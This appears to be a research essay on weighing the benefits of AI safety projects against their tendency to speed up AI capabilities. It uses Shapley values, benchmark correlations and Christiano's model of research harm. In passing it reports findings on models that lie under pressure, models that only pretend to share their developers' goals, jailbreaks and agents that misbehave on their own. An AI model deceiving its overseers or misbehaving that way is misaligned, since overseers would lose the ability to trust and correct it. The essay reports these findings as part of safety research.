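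The lead also depends on how many teams hold back. Suppose ten teams could produce a result, each is equally likely to find it in any given month, and the first to find it would take six months on average. If one team holds back, the average wait rises to about 6.7 months, a delay of about three weeks. If five safety teams hold back together, it rises to a year, a delay of six months.

Benefits can be lost in the same way. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* describes three vaccine teams, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and both others fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent. Suppose, as a commenter does, that a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. A team that expects the other two to go ahead calculates an expected gain of 0.125 × 8 = 1, which is less than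 the cost, so it drops out. If all three reason like this, there is no vaccine, although a single attempt would have had an expected net value of 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2.

The commenter defended the 12.5 percent as correct for a team that knows the others will try. But if the others are making the same calculation, the team can't know that, and the figure no longer holds. With only three teams, the commenter proposed that they talk and agree how many should try.

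### Dividing the credit

Suppose a project does 100 units of good if Ann and Ben both work on it, and none if either is missing. Ann's counterfactual impact is 100 − 0 = 100, and so is Ben's. Both figures are correct, but a funder who adds them gets 200 units for a project that did 100.

The Shapley value, from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides the 100 without double counting. It imagines the people joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. If Ann arrives first, she adds nothing, because the project still lacks Ben. If she arrives second, she adds 100. Her Shapley value is therefore:

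**½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50**

Ben's value is also 50, so the two add up to 100. The same answer follows from requiring that the values sum to the total and that people in identical positions get equal amounts. Two more requirements determine the formula for less symmetrical cases. Someone who never adds anything must get nothing, and a person's value from two projects together must be the sum of their values from each.

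Sempere argues that people should choose the option that gives them the highest Shapley value. For example, twenty people might have a choice between a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them and separate projects worth 10 each. Anyone who assumes that the other nineteen will join calculates a counterfactual impact of 100 for the joint project and 10 for working alone. If all twenty reason this way, they join and produce a total of 100. Each person's Shapley value is only 5 for the joint project, so if they choose by Shapley value, they work separately and produce a total of 200.

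He also applies it to hiring. If a job worth 100 has seven equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle, each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero. An applicant adds something only when the employer comes first in the order and that applicant second, which has a probability of 1/8 × 1/7. Each applicant therefore gets about 1.8, and the employer, who created the job, gets 87.5. Sempere gives 2.38 and 85.71, which are the figures for six applicants.

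The Shapley value is a good way to share credit. In *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, Sempere splits the value of donations redirected by a review of AI alignment charities equally between the review's author, the donors and the charities. But the split depends on whom one counts. In another of his examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, even though the reminders did the same amount of good. *Shapley values an introductory example* holds that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct, although the Shapley value has several sensible properties.

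The split can mislead someone deciding whether to do something else, because it doesn't show how much would be lost without them. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have been enough. If calculus is worth 100, each has a Shapley value of 50, the same as Ann and Ben. Yet the world loses 100 if Ann leaves and nothing if Newton leaves.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* retells a case of this kind from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people can save a hundred lives if all of them join a rescue. One of them could instead save fifty others alone. An equal share of the rescue is 25 lives, so a person who maximizes their share goes off alone, and the hundred die. Joining the rescue is better because it saves a hundred lives instead of fifty. The last of the twenty people in Sempere's example faces the same choice if the other nineteen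 have irrevocably committed to the joint project. That person should join, because the world then gets 100 instead of 10.

If nobody has committed yet, the comparison should include how the others would respond. Someone who could persuade the other nineteen to work separately should compare 200 with 100, and this counterfactual reasoning leads to the outcome Sempere prefers. The three vaccine teams show why the others' response matters more than how the value is split. Their joint effort is worth 0.875 × 8 − 6 = 1, so each team has a Shapley value of one third. That is better than the zero from doing nothing, so all three go ahead, even though one or two attempts would have been worth 2 in total.

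*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* objects that counterfactual reasoning makes donors uncooperative. It cites GiveWell, which considered whether large health funders would spend less on a programme because GiveWell was funding it, and counted money that replaced theirs as having no impact on that programme. The post is right that large funders adjust to each other's decisions every year, so none of them can assume the others' decisions are final. But this is a reason to predict how the other funders will react over several years, including what they will do with the money they save, and dividing the credit would not provide that prediction.

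### The three benefits after the discount

The researcher's choice among P, Q and R is a decision, so each benefit needs the counterfactual share.

| Project | Benefit (microdooms averted) | Share | Benefit that would not have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: monitoring method | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Q: capabilities test | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| R: audit tool | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |

A share of 0.5 can describe different situations. For P, it could mean that a rival would publish a similar method two and a half years later, halfway through the method's useful life. For Q, it could mean that there is a 50% chance another group is about to release an equally good test, and that if not, nobody else would build one. A few emails to likely rivals might reveal which is true for Q, which would move the share close to 0 or 1.

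The discount puts R ahead of P, although R's full benefit is a quarter smaller. R would lose that lead if its share fell from 0.8 to two thirds, or if P's share rose to 0.6. Before subtracting acceleration harm, Q still has the largest discounted benefit, but it would tie with R if its share fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

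## Finding and measuring a project's effect on AI capabilities

The acceleration harm in the running example is invented. For a real project, a researcher has to work out how the project could speed up AI and which of those effects are measurable.

### How safety work can speed up AI

Some safety techniques also improve performance. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes. An influential version made image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Other researchers, however, found that adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge this result but regard it as a one-off gain with little room for more.

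A technique can also make a model easier to sell without making it more capable. When chatbots were new, they often stated falsehoods confidently, which was a major obstacle to using them in products such as Google's. Research that makes models more honest reduces that obstacle, and the extra revenue can pay for further development.

Safety work may also attract attention and investment. The usual example is ChatGPT, which drew on alignment research and brought billions of dollars into AI, though people disagree about how much the research sped this up.

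Ideas from safety research can spread to people who build more capable systems. In December 2022, the designers of H3, a new language model architecture, compared designs on a small task from interpretability research. In a forum debate, a safety researcher who considers interpretability low-risk replied to this kind of example by saying they could not name a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate.

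Finally, people trained in safety may go on to do capabilities work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports on a survey of former participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Three who had finished before winter 2023–24 described themselves as working on capabilities. Two were helping with pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also did alignment work, and the third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve safety. The programme has since grown to 446 fellows, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says about 80 percent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. The other 20 percent are not all doing capabilities work, and some of those who are would have done it without the training.

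One senior person's move may matter more than the moves of several junior people. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, planned to leave and lead Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. It is debatable whether this counts as a loss of talent from safety work, because Epoch AI's measurements and forecasts of AI progress are useful both to people who want faster progress and to people who fear it.

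### Reporting safety and capabilities together

Effects on a model's own abilities are the easiest to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves a general ability, such as accuracy at classifying photographs or the score in Atari games.

Researchers need both numbers because many safety scores rise anyway as models get better. One example is the score for anomaly detection, the ability to flag inputs unlike those a model has learned from. Suppose that each extra point of accuracy normally comes with half a point of anomaly detection. A method that adds 2 points of accuracy and 4 points of detection has added 3 points of detection beyond the usual amount. If it had added only 1 point of detection, the model would be no safer than its accuracy predicts. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot both scores for real image models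 and find that they tend to rise together, but that researchers can improve detection without much effect on accuracy.

They also wrote a questionnaire of 15 questions, the x-risk sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. The first eight ask how the work would make advanced AI safer. For example, one asks whether the approach costs so much in performance that competition would discourage its use. Six more concern the balance between safety and capabilities:

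- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- What is one way in which it could hasten capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, planning, efficiency or reasoning?
- Among people, does the ability in question go with general cognitive ability or education?
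- Does the gain in safety come along with, or as a result of, a gain in other capabilities?

The question about people is based on the view that humans are the only general intelligence already available for study. If cleverer people are usually better at a skill, more capable models may be too. The final question is a place to add clarifications. No single answer is enough to determine whether a project is worthwhile.

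One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked examples is a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the games' creators changed a widely used software library so that it generated text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge in the project's sheet that this contributes to capabilities research, but they consider the effect small because other tools already gave similar speedups. Someone who knows those tools could check this claim of replaceability.

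A 2023 paper on representation engineering, a way of reading and steering what goes on inside a model, also included a completed sheet. According to the sheet, the balance was favourable because the method nudges the behaviour of a fixed model, so it does not make the model broadly more capable. The harm listed was that people might worry less about AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and that companies or countries might then race harder. The boxes for a link with human aptitude and for safety gained through capabilities were unticked.

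This answer is more useful than just saying the project is safe, because it includes a harm that no test of the model would reveal. But the questionnaire has no question about how large the harm is, and the people answering it are judging their own work. In this case, one of them, Hendrycks, was also an author of the questionnaire.

### Which safety tests track general ability

If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. *Safetywashing*, a paper named after this practice, looked for such scores using models available in 2024. It tested 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions.

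They first gave each model a single capability score from 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test results that varies most between models. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on test *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test, then:

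**capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂**

This one number captured 71 percent of the variation among chat models and 78 percent among base models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large chat model, scored 4.85, and a version of Qwen-1.5 with only half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The authors then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. They oriented every test so that a higher score is safer. In all, they report 24 safety measures for language models and four for vision models. These are some of the results for chat models:

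| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | gives answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
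| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

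For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS is as much a test of general ability as most capability tests are. QuALITY and GPQA are on the list of safety tests because researchers use them in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The paper calls any correlation below 0.40 low. About half of the safety tests had high correlations. The results were similar for correlations with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

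A negative figure means that more capable models did worse. WMDP is an extreme case because models score better on it by knowing less, and a model that knows more biology usually knows more that could help someone make a weapon.

The study also shows how much can depend on the choice of score. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two parts:

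**Brier score = calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)**

Here *p* is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence, and a lower Brier score is better. Suppose one model is 60 percent confident in every answer and right 60 percent of the time, while another is 95 percent confident in every answer and right 95 percent of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. The second model looks better calibrated by Brier score only because it is more accurate.

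*Safetywashing* advises researchers to leave problems that scaling will probably solve and work on those that will remain or get worse. This advice matters for estimating a project's benefit as well as its harm. If developers will improve a safety property anyway by making models more capable, most of what a safety team contributes to it would have happened without the team.

### Newer models and tests

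The models in that comparison are now old, but a single capability score still describes newer models well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 tests, and 0.68 even between tests from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one number closely predicts results across 39 tests.

Scores on safety tests that measure how a model chooses to behave, rather than what it knows, tend not to rise with general capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures lying separately from being wrong. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) but negatively with honesty under pressure (−0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models are inclined to misuse dangerous capabilities. It found that this inclination was only weakly related to general capability, measured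 by how often users prefer a model's answers. For AI agents, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test measures safety well, or that different safety tests measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused nine of the tests that *Safetywashing* had found to be distinct from capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many barely correlated with one another.

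The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It tested 53 models on 17 capability tests and 39 safety tests. Safety tests with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. Some kinds of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another. These patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

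One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. Since companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, a model that has only become better at reasoning can appear less biased.

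These correlations can also change with the models in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20 models. Among the same 20, a score that gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge.

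*Safetywashing* uses 26 chat models, which is not many more. If the models were independent, its correlation of 0.33 for Discrim-Eval would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.6, and its 0.82 for ETHICS with one from about 0.6 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is greater, because models from the same developer resemble each other. The strong correlations are therefore fairly reliable, but low ones are hard to distinguish from moderate ones.

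### What the measurements leave out

Correlations across models that differ in size, training data and developer can't show the effect of one safety method. One of the tests in the representation engineering paper was TruthfulQA, which has a correlation of 0.81 with capability. But steering a fixed model could raise its TruthfulQA score without making it better at mathematics. A team could also improve a model's resistance to jailbreaks by first training a much more capable model, even though that resistance has no positive correlation with capability. To find a method's effect, researchers have to test the same model with and without it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

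Even that comparison would show no effect for P, Q or R. A monitoring method, a capabilities test and an audit tool all leave the model unchanged, so its accuracy would be the same before and after. Their assumed harms come entirely from how people respond, so for projects like these, a measured capability gain of zero is almost no evidence of how large the acceleration harm is.

Finding effects through investment, ideas and staff requires other evidence. A researcher can ask developers whether a missing safety feature is holding up a product, look for capabilities papers that build on earlier work of the same kind, and find out where former trainees now work. Such evidence shows whether an effect exists, but using it to estimate how much sooner AI advances arrive is much harder. For example, a researcher who learns that two MATS alumni joined pretraining work still doesn't know how many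 days sooner the next model arrived as a result.

### Avoiding capability gains or outweighing them

One reason to avoid any project that makes models more capable, even if the safety gain is large, is that there is plenty of other work to do. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that capabilities research has enough people, so safety researchers can leave it to the rest of the field and use the results later. They also doubt that a well-meaning organisation could keep a reliable lead by racing ahead. Even if it could, spending more on safety might reduce risk further.

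The other part concerns human judgement. In a forum debate, a defender of avoidance agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but thought researchers should not use it as their everyday rule. The effects are uncertain, competition rewards more capable models, and people are good at finding reasons to do what they already want. In a large field, a rule against measurable capability gains is harder to bend than one that allows them whenever they seem worthwhile.

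The main critic in that debate thought this would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. For the same labour, they would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capability progress than one unit of safety progress and none of capability progress. Unreliability holds back many uses of AI, so any research that makes real systems more reliable will also make them more valuable. A rule against all such effects would exclude much of the work that solves problems people actually have.

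They disagreed less than this suggests. The defender did not want to count every commercial benefit as a harm, since even talking about existential risk can attract investment, and nobody should stop talking about it. The critic was sympathetic to a rule against building bigger models early just to study their dangers. Building them early speeds up AI more than most safety research does, and researchers can do much of the same work later, when such models exist anyway. The remaining dispute is over work that greatly improves safety but raises general ability as a side effect. The critic has the better argument if the estimates are sound, because avoiding such work gives up a large benefit to prevent a small harm. Avoiding it is safer when the only estimate comes from people who want to do the project.

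People who accept some capability gain still need a way to weigh it, and the ratio of capabilities work to safety work can mislead them. In a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a training programme that sends 500 people into each field would lower the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. A programme that sends 250 people into safety and none into capabilities would lower it only to 8:1. The first programme produces the better ratio, but it also adds 500 people to the work of making AI more powerful. Whether its extra 250 safety researchers make up for them depends on what each group does, which the ratio doesn't measure.

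In the running example, the ratio of benefit to harm is 40 / 4 = 10 for P, 30 / 5 = 6 for R and 60 / 36 ≈ 1.7 for Q, so P ranks first. But the share that would not have happened anyway cancels out of the ratio, so the ranking doesn't reflect the fact that R is the project other people are least likely to do.

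## Weighing faster AI progress against the safety gain

A project might make AI systems easier to monitor and also bring the next generation of models forward by a day. To subtract the harm from the benefit, the researcher needs to know how bad a day of faster progress is compared with the safety gain.

### A model of the whole field

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to compare them in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. He agreed that people should try to slow the development of unsafe AI, but doubted that side effects on capabilities should weigh heavily in the choice between safety projects. His model has three factors:

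- *A* is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers. Christiano guessed 1 to 10 percent, depending on how broadly one defines safety research.
- *B* is how much a safety researcher who ignores side effects speeds up capabilities, compared with someone who works on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent.
- *C* is how bad it is to speed up capabilities by a month, compared with how good it is to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

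The harm of safety research, as a fraction of its benefit, is then:

**harm / benefit = A × B × C**

By Christiano's guesses, the harm is 1 to 10 percent of the benefit. Suppose *A* is 10 percent. While safety researchers advance their own field by a month, they also do 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months of capabilities work, which brings dangerous AI about seven hours closer. If faster capabilities are ten times as bad as faster safety research is good, those seven hours cancel three days of the month's safety progress.

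The guess for *C* reflects what people lose when dangerous AI arrives a month early. They lose a month of safety research and of everything else that would have lowered the risk, such as preparation by governments. A *C* of 10 means that safety research is about a tenth of all this activity. Christiano thought *C* used to be much lower, because few people were preparing, and would rise as the wider world responded to AI. By that reasoning, it is probably higher now than in 2023. Doubling it to 20 would double the harm to between 2 and 20 percent of the benefit.

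The guess for *B* is more controversial. Christiano's impression was that other people in AI safety would put it at about 1, and often at about 10 for good alignment work. The result depends heavily on who is right:

| *B* | Harm as a share of benefit if *A* is 1 percent | Harm as a share of benefit if *A* is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 100 percent |
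| 10 | 100 percent | 1,000 percent |

Christiano accepted that side effects would be worth thinking about if *B* were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if it were 10. But he thought most of the factors the model leaves out reduce the harm. For example, better chips, experience with products and newly trained staff also advance AI. He estimated that capabilities research accounts for less than 30 percent of what brings powerful AI closer. Multiplying by 0.3 lowers the harm to between 0.3 and 3 percent of the benefit, and his own estimate was about 1 percent. Elsewhere he guessed that 10 percent more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because they would get in each other's way and computing power matters so much.

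He also considered the harm caution can do. If safety researchers avoid 30 percent of possible topics, they crowd into the remaining 70 percent and duplicate more of each other's work. He guessed that this does at least two to four times as much damage as reducing work on every topic evenly.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks alignment research has to proceed one step after another, while many people can advance capabilities in parallel. If so, hiring more safety researchers cannot make up for lost time, so the harm of faster progress is larger and *C* should be higher. Christiano disagreed and thought Soares had given no real evidence or argument for the claim.

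Christiano suspected that many people who call a safety project harmful mainly believe that it does not make AI safer. If so, their disagreement with its supporters is about the benefit, because a project that does not make AI safer is a waste of time even if it has no side effects.

The model can reproduce the harms of the three invented projects. If *A* is 0.1 and *C* is 10, their product is 1, so the ratio of harm to benefit equals *B*. Project P's harm of 4 microdooms corresponds to a *B* of 0.1, Q's harm of 36 to a *B* of 0.6, and R's harm of 5 to a *B* of one sixth.

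This goes beyond what Christiano proposed, because his model describes the average of a whole field. Applying it to one project assumes that the project is as useful as average safety work, but the earlier guesses for P made it ten times as useful as an average year. An average year would then avert 4 microdooms and, at a *B* of 0.1, add 0.4. At the same *B*, P would add 4, which would require the researcher to speed up capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities researcher does. An unusually useful project can therefore have a low ratio of harm to benefit even if its side effects are large for one person's work.

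### The founding of AI companies

Christiano's guess for *B* covers the side effects of safety research, but some people who worried about AI safety have also sped up AI on purpose. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant defended safety research by arguing that safety researchers are a small share of the people advancing capabilities and a much larger share of the people advancing safety. Another replied that OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both closely tied to safety researchers, account for a huge proportion of the past decade's capabilities progress. If helping to create such companies counts as capabilities work, safety-minded people did a significant share of that work.

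In Christiano's model, *A* × *B* is the capabilities progress that safety researchers cause, as a fraction of what all AI researchers would achieve. If safety-minded people caused a fifth of the past decade's progress, then *A* × *B* was 0.2 and *B* was between 2 and 20. With a *C* of 10, the harm would have been twice the benefit. But if *C* was only 2 in those years, when there was less useful preparation to lose, the harm would have been 40 percent of the benefit.

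Christiano thought AI researchers persistently overvalued clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. He believed that to the extent safety-minded people accelerated AI, they did so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 was a deliberate advance in capabilities, not a by-product of safety research. Someone choosing between P, Q and R is not deciding whether to found a company, so OpenAI's history provides little evidence about the side effects of a monitoring method.

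The defender in the 2026 discussion also argued that safety researchers' past effect on AI progress is a poor guide to the effect of adding one more now. A decade ago, few people in machine learning took AGI seriously, and safety researchers were a large share of those who did, which gave them unusual influence over the companies that set out to build it. Now that many employees of those companies take AGI seriously, one more safety researcher speeds up progress much less. The defender did not consider this clear-cut, and conceded that a 2021 prediction that safety researchers would considerably accelerate AI progress looked accurate in hindsight.

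The critic was not convinced, and argued that many researchers talk about AGI because it has become respectable, but people who think independently about advanced AI still work out what to build next. The critic thought Anthropic caught up with older rivals partly because its staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously.

Safety researchers also still have close ties to a leading company. According to the 2026 post *Have we already lost?*, Anthropic was probably the largest employer of AI safety talent in 2024, adjusted for skill, though it had less than half of the total. By the post's account, the community's investment has since become largely concentrated there. But a company that already has money, staff and a plan depends less on its next hire than it did on its founders, so the defender is probably right that the typical effect has fallen.

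The average effect may have fallen less than the typical one. If a project has a 1 percent chance of inspiring work that speeds up AI fifty times as much as a capabilities researcher does, that chance alone adds 0.5 to its expected *B*, five times Christiano's guess for ordinary side effects. A researcher who expects a project to produce a new plan for building powerful AI, rather than a tool for checking it, should therefore use a higher *B*.

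### Whether early gains compound

Any estimate of the harm also depends on how far an advance today moves the date of dangerous AI. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, disagreed with Conjecture, the AI safety company that published *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, about whether early gains compound.

Shah's reply concerned exponential growth, *dC/dt = kC*, where *C* now stands for the level of capabilities and *k* for their growth rate. Suppose the level is 100 and doubles every year. A breakthrough lifts it to 106, which the field would otherwise have reached in ln(1.06) / ln(2) = 0.084 years, or about one month. Ten years later, the level is more than 6,000 points higher than it would have been. But the field still reaches every later level only about one month early, because the level stays 6 percent higher than it would have been, and growing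 by 6 percent always takes about one month at this rate.

Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If that amount grows by 20 percent a year, Conjecture argued, it is worth far more after ten years. That is correct, since it grows to $12.4 billion. But if total investment starts at $100 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money puts the total 40 days ahead of where it would have been, both at the start and ten years later.

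One commenter thought that compounding might matter on a hyperbolic curve, which rises even faster than an exponential one. It does not, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the current level. If the speed at level *C* is *f(C)*, then a jump from *C*₀ to *C*₁ saves:

**time saved = ∫ dC / f(C), from C₀ to C₁**

This is the time the field would have needed to get from *C*₀ to *C*₁ without the jump. The rest of the path takes as long as before, whatever its shape.

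The speed of progress also depends on how much money, computing power and labour go into research. If these inputs grow regardless of a breakthrough, the time it saves shrinks. Suppose a breakthrough saves the field a month of work at today's pace, and inputs double every year. In about two years and seven months, inputs will be six times larger, and the field will do a month of today's work in about five days. If dangerous AI is about to arrive at that point, the breakthrough will have brought it forward by only about five days.

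Dangerous AI arrives even earlier if the jump in capabilities attracts investment that would never have come otherwise. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and inputs would have stayed constant. A breakthrough saves a month of work and permanently raises inputs by 5 percent. The remaining 59 months of work then take 59 / 1.05 = 56.2 months, so dangerous AI arrives 3.8 months early instead of one. If it had been ten years away, it would arrive 6.7 months early. But if investors would have made the same decisions a month later anyway, capabilities, investment and dangerous AI all arrive just one month early.

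Shah was therefore right about the exponential curve, while Conjecture's concern is justified for advances that bring in lasting new resources. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offered weak evidence from preliminary, unpublished work. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed not to affect the later percentage rate of progress. That fits a constant lead better than a growing or shrinking one, but the dataset was small and the group had done no rigorous statistics.

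To estimate how much a project speeds up AI progress, a safety researcher should therefore start with the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. They should lower the estimate if research inputs are growing quickly and raise it if the result is likely to persuade new investors. An obscure paper on training efficiency probably has little effect on investment, while a popular product such as ChatGPT may have a large effect.

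### When faster progress now might help

Some researchers argue that drawing out the abilities of current AI systems can lower the risk. If nobody does so, an overhang builds up, meaning that existing hardware or models could do more than anyone has got them to do. People then underestimate AI and prepare too little. When somebody finds the missing technique, capabilities jump, and there is less time to respond.

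Christiano put numbers on this argument. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because chips, investment and training new staff also take time. In terms of the earlier calculation, research inputs would be twice as large at the end. The world would lose a year of the current, less dangerous period but gain half a year with more advanced systems before the most dangerous ones arrive.

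He thought the later time was worth more. Researchers can then study systems more like the dangerous ones, and governments and companies take the risk more seriously. If a later year is worth *v* times as much as a current year, the result in current years is:

**net gain = 0.5v − 1**

At *v* = 2, the gain and the loss are equal. At *v* = 3, the world gains the equivalent of half a current year, while at *v* = 1.5 it loses a quarter of one.

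In 2023, Christiano thought faster AI progress had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, though he expected he might later change his mind. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because people would have had more time to study such systems and respond. Writers at Conjecture agreed that faster progress had once been beneficial, but thought the change came at about GPT-2. The case for speeding up also weakens as dangerous AI approaches, because the time lost is then itself late and valuable. If *v* falls to 1, each year of faster progress means losing half a year.

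Conjecture objected that there is no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Shah answered that this was the point of the argument, since the discovery prevents a later surprise. Conjecture's objection about safety is stronger. Nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe to add to which models, so a technique that was harmless on GPT-3 might be dangerous on a later model. Discovering a capability a year early is worth little as a warning if that discovery causes the catastrophe.

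They also doubted that other people would always have closed the gap. They thought AI research came to focus on ever larger general models partly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to them. Without those models, researchers might have taken a safer approach, such as splitting problems into parts for smaller systems. If so, the early advance did not prevent a later jump along the same path, because the field might never have taken that path.

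Another commenter set out when closing an overhang would be obviously good:

- Someone is almost certain to close it sooner or later.
- Impressive results do not lead anyone to invest earlier.
- Extra time with the new capabilities does not lead to further discoveries.
- The overhang is not the only thing standing between the world and AGI.

The commenter imagined an extreme case in which AGI will certainly arrive in ten years and pressing a button would make the next five years of progress happen today. Progress would then stop for five years before continuing as it would have without the button. Pressing it would give safety researchers five years with more advanced systems without making AGI arrive sooner. At the other extreme, an overhang is all that prevents AGI, so closing it brings AGI immediately.

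Real cases lie between these. The commenter concluded that it is prudent not to close an overhang unless one is confident that the conditions hold. Shah objected that some bad effects are not enough to rule out an action, and that people should compare the size of the harm with that of the benefit. He is right for an expected-value estimate, where the conditions only need to hold well enough that the time gained later is worth more than the time lost. Even this is hard to meet, because impressive results usually attract investment and lead to further discoveries.

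### Safer systems that people use more

Safety work can also raise the risk without making any model more capable, if it makes people more willing to use dangerous systems. The probability of catastrophe is the chance that someone deploys such a system multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of deployment is 50 percent and the risk after deployment is 20 percent:

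**50 percent × 20 percent = 10 percent**

Safety researchers lower the risk after deployment to 15 percent, but the safer system is more attractive and the chance of deployment rises to 80 percent:

**80 percent × 15 percent = 12 percent**

Each deployed system is a quarter less dangerous, but total risk has risen by a fifth. The safety work would have removed 2.5 percentage points of risk at the old deployment rate, while the extra deployment adds 4.5 points. Project P's harm of 4 microdooms arises the same way, because monitoring would encourage developers to use their systems more.

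The safety work in this example does harm only if the chance of deployment rises above 67 percent. If the chance was already above 75 percent, the work cannot do harm, because certain deployment at a 15 percent risk is no worse than a 75 percent chance of deployment at a 20 percent risk. Someone who thinks companies will deploy powerful systems almost regardless of the danger therefore has little reason to worry that safety work will do harm by making deployment more likely.

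Faster progress matters more when a company is holding back a system because of its risk. A company's leaders do not want to die or to sell a product that fails disastrously, so they will accept only so much risk. But their limit is too high for society, because most of the people who would be harmed are outside the company. Suppose a company will deploy a system if it believes the risk is below 5 percent. Research that lowers the risk from 4 to 2 percent halves the danger, since the company would have deployed the system anyway. Research that lowers it from 8 to 4 percent leads the company to deploy a system it would have held back, which raises the danger from zero to 4 percent, at least until another company deploys something similar.

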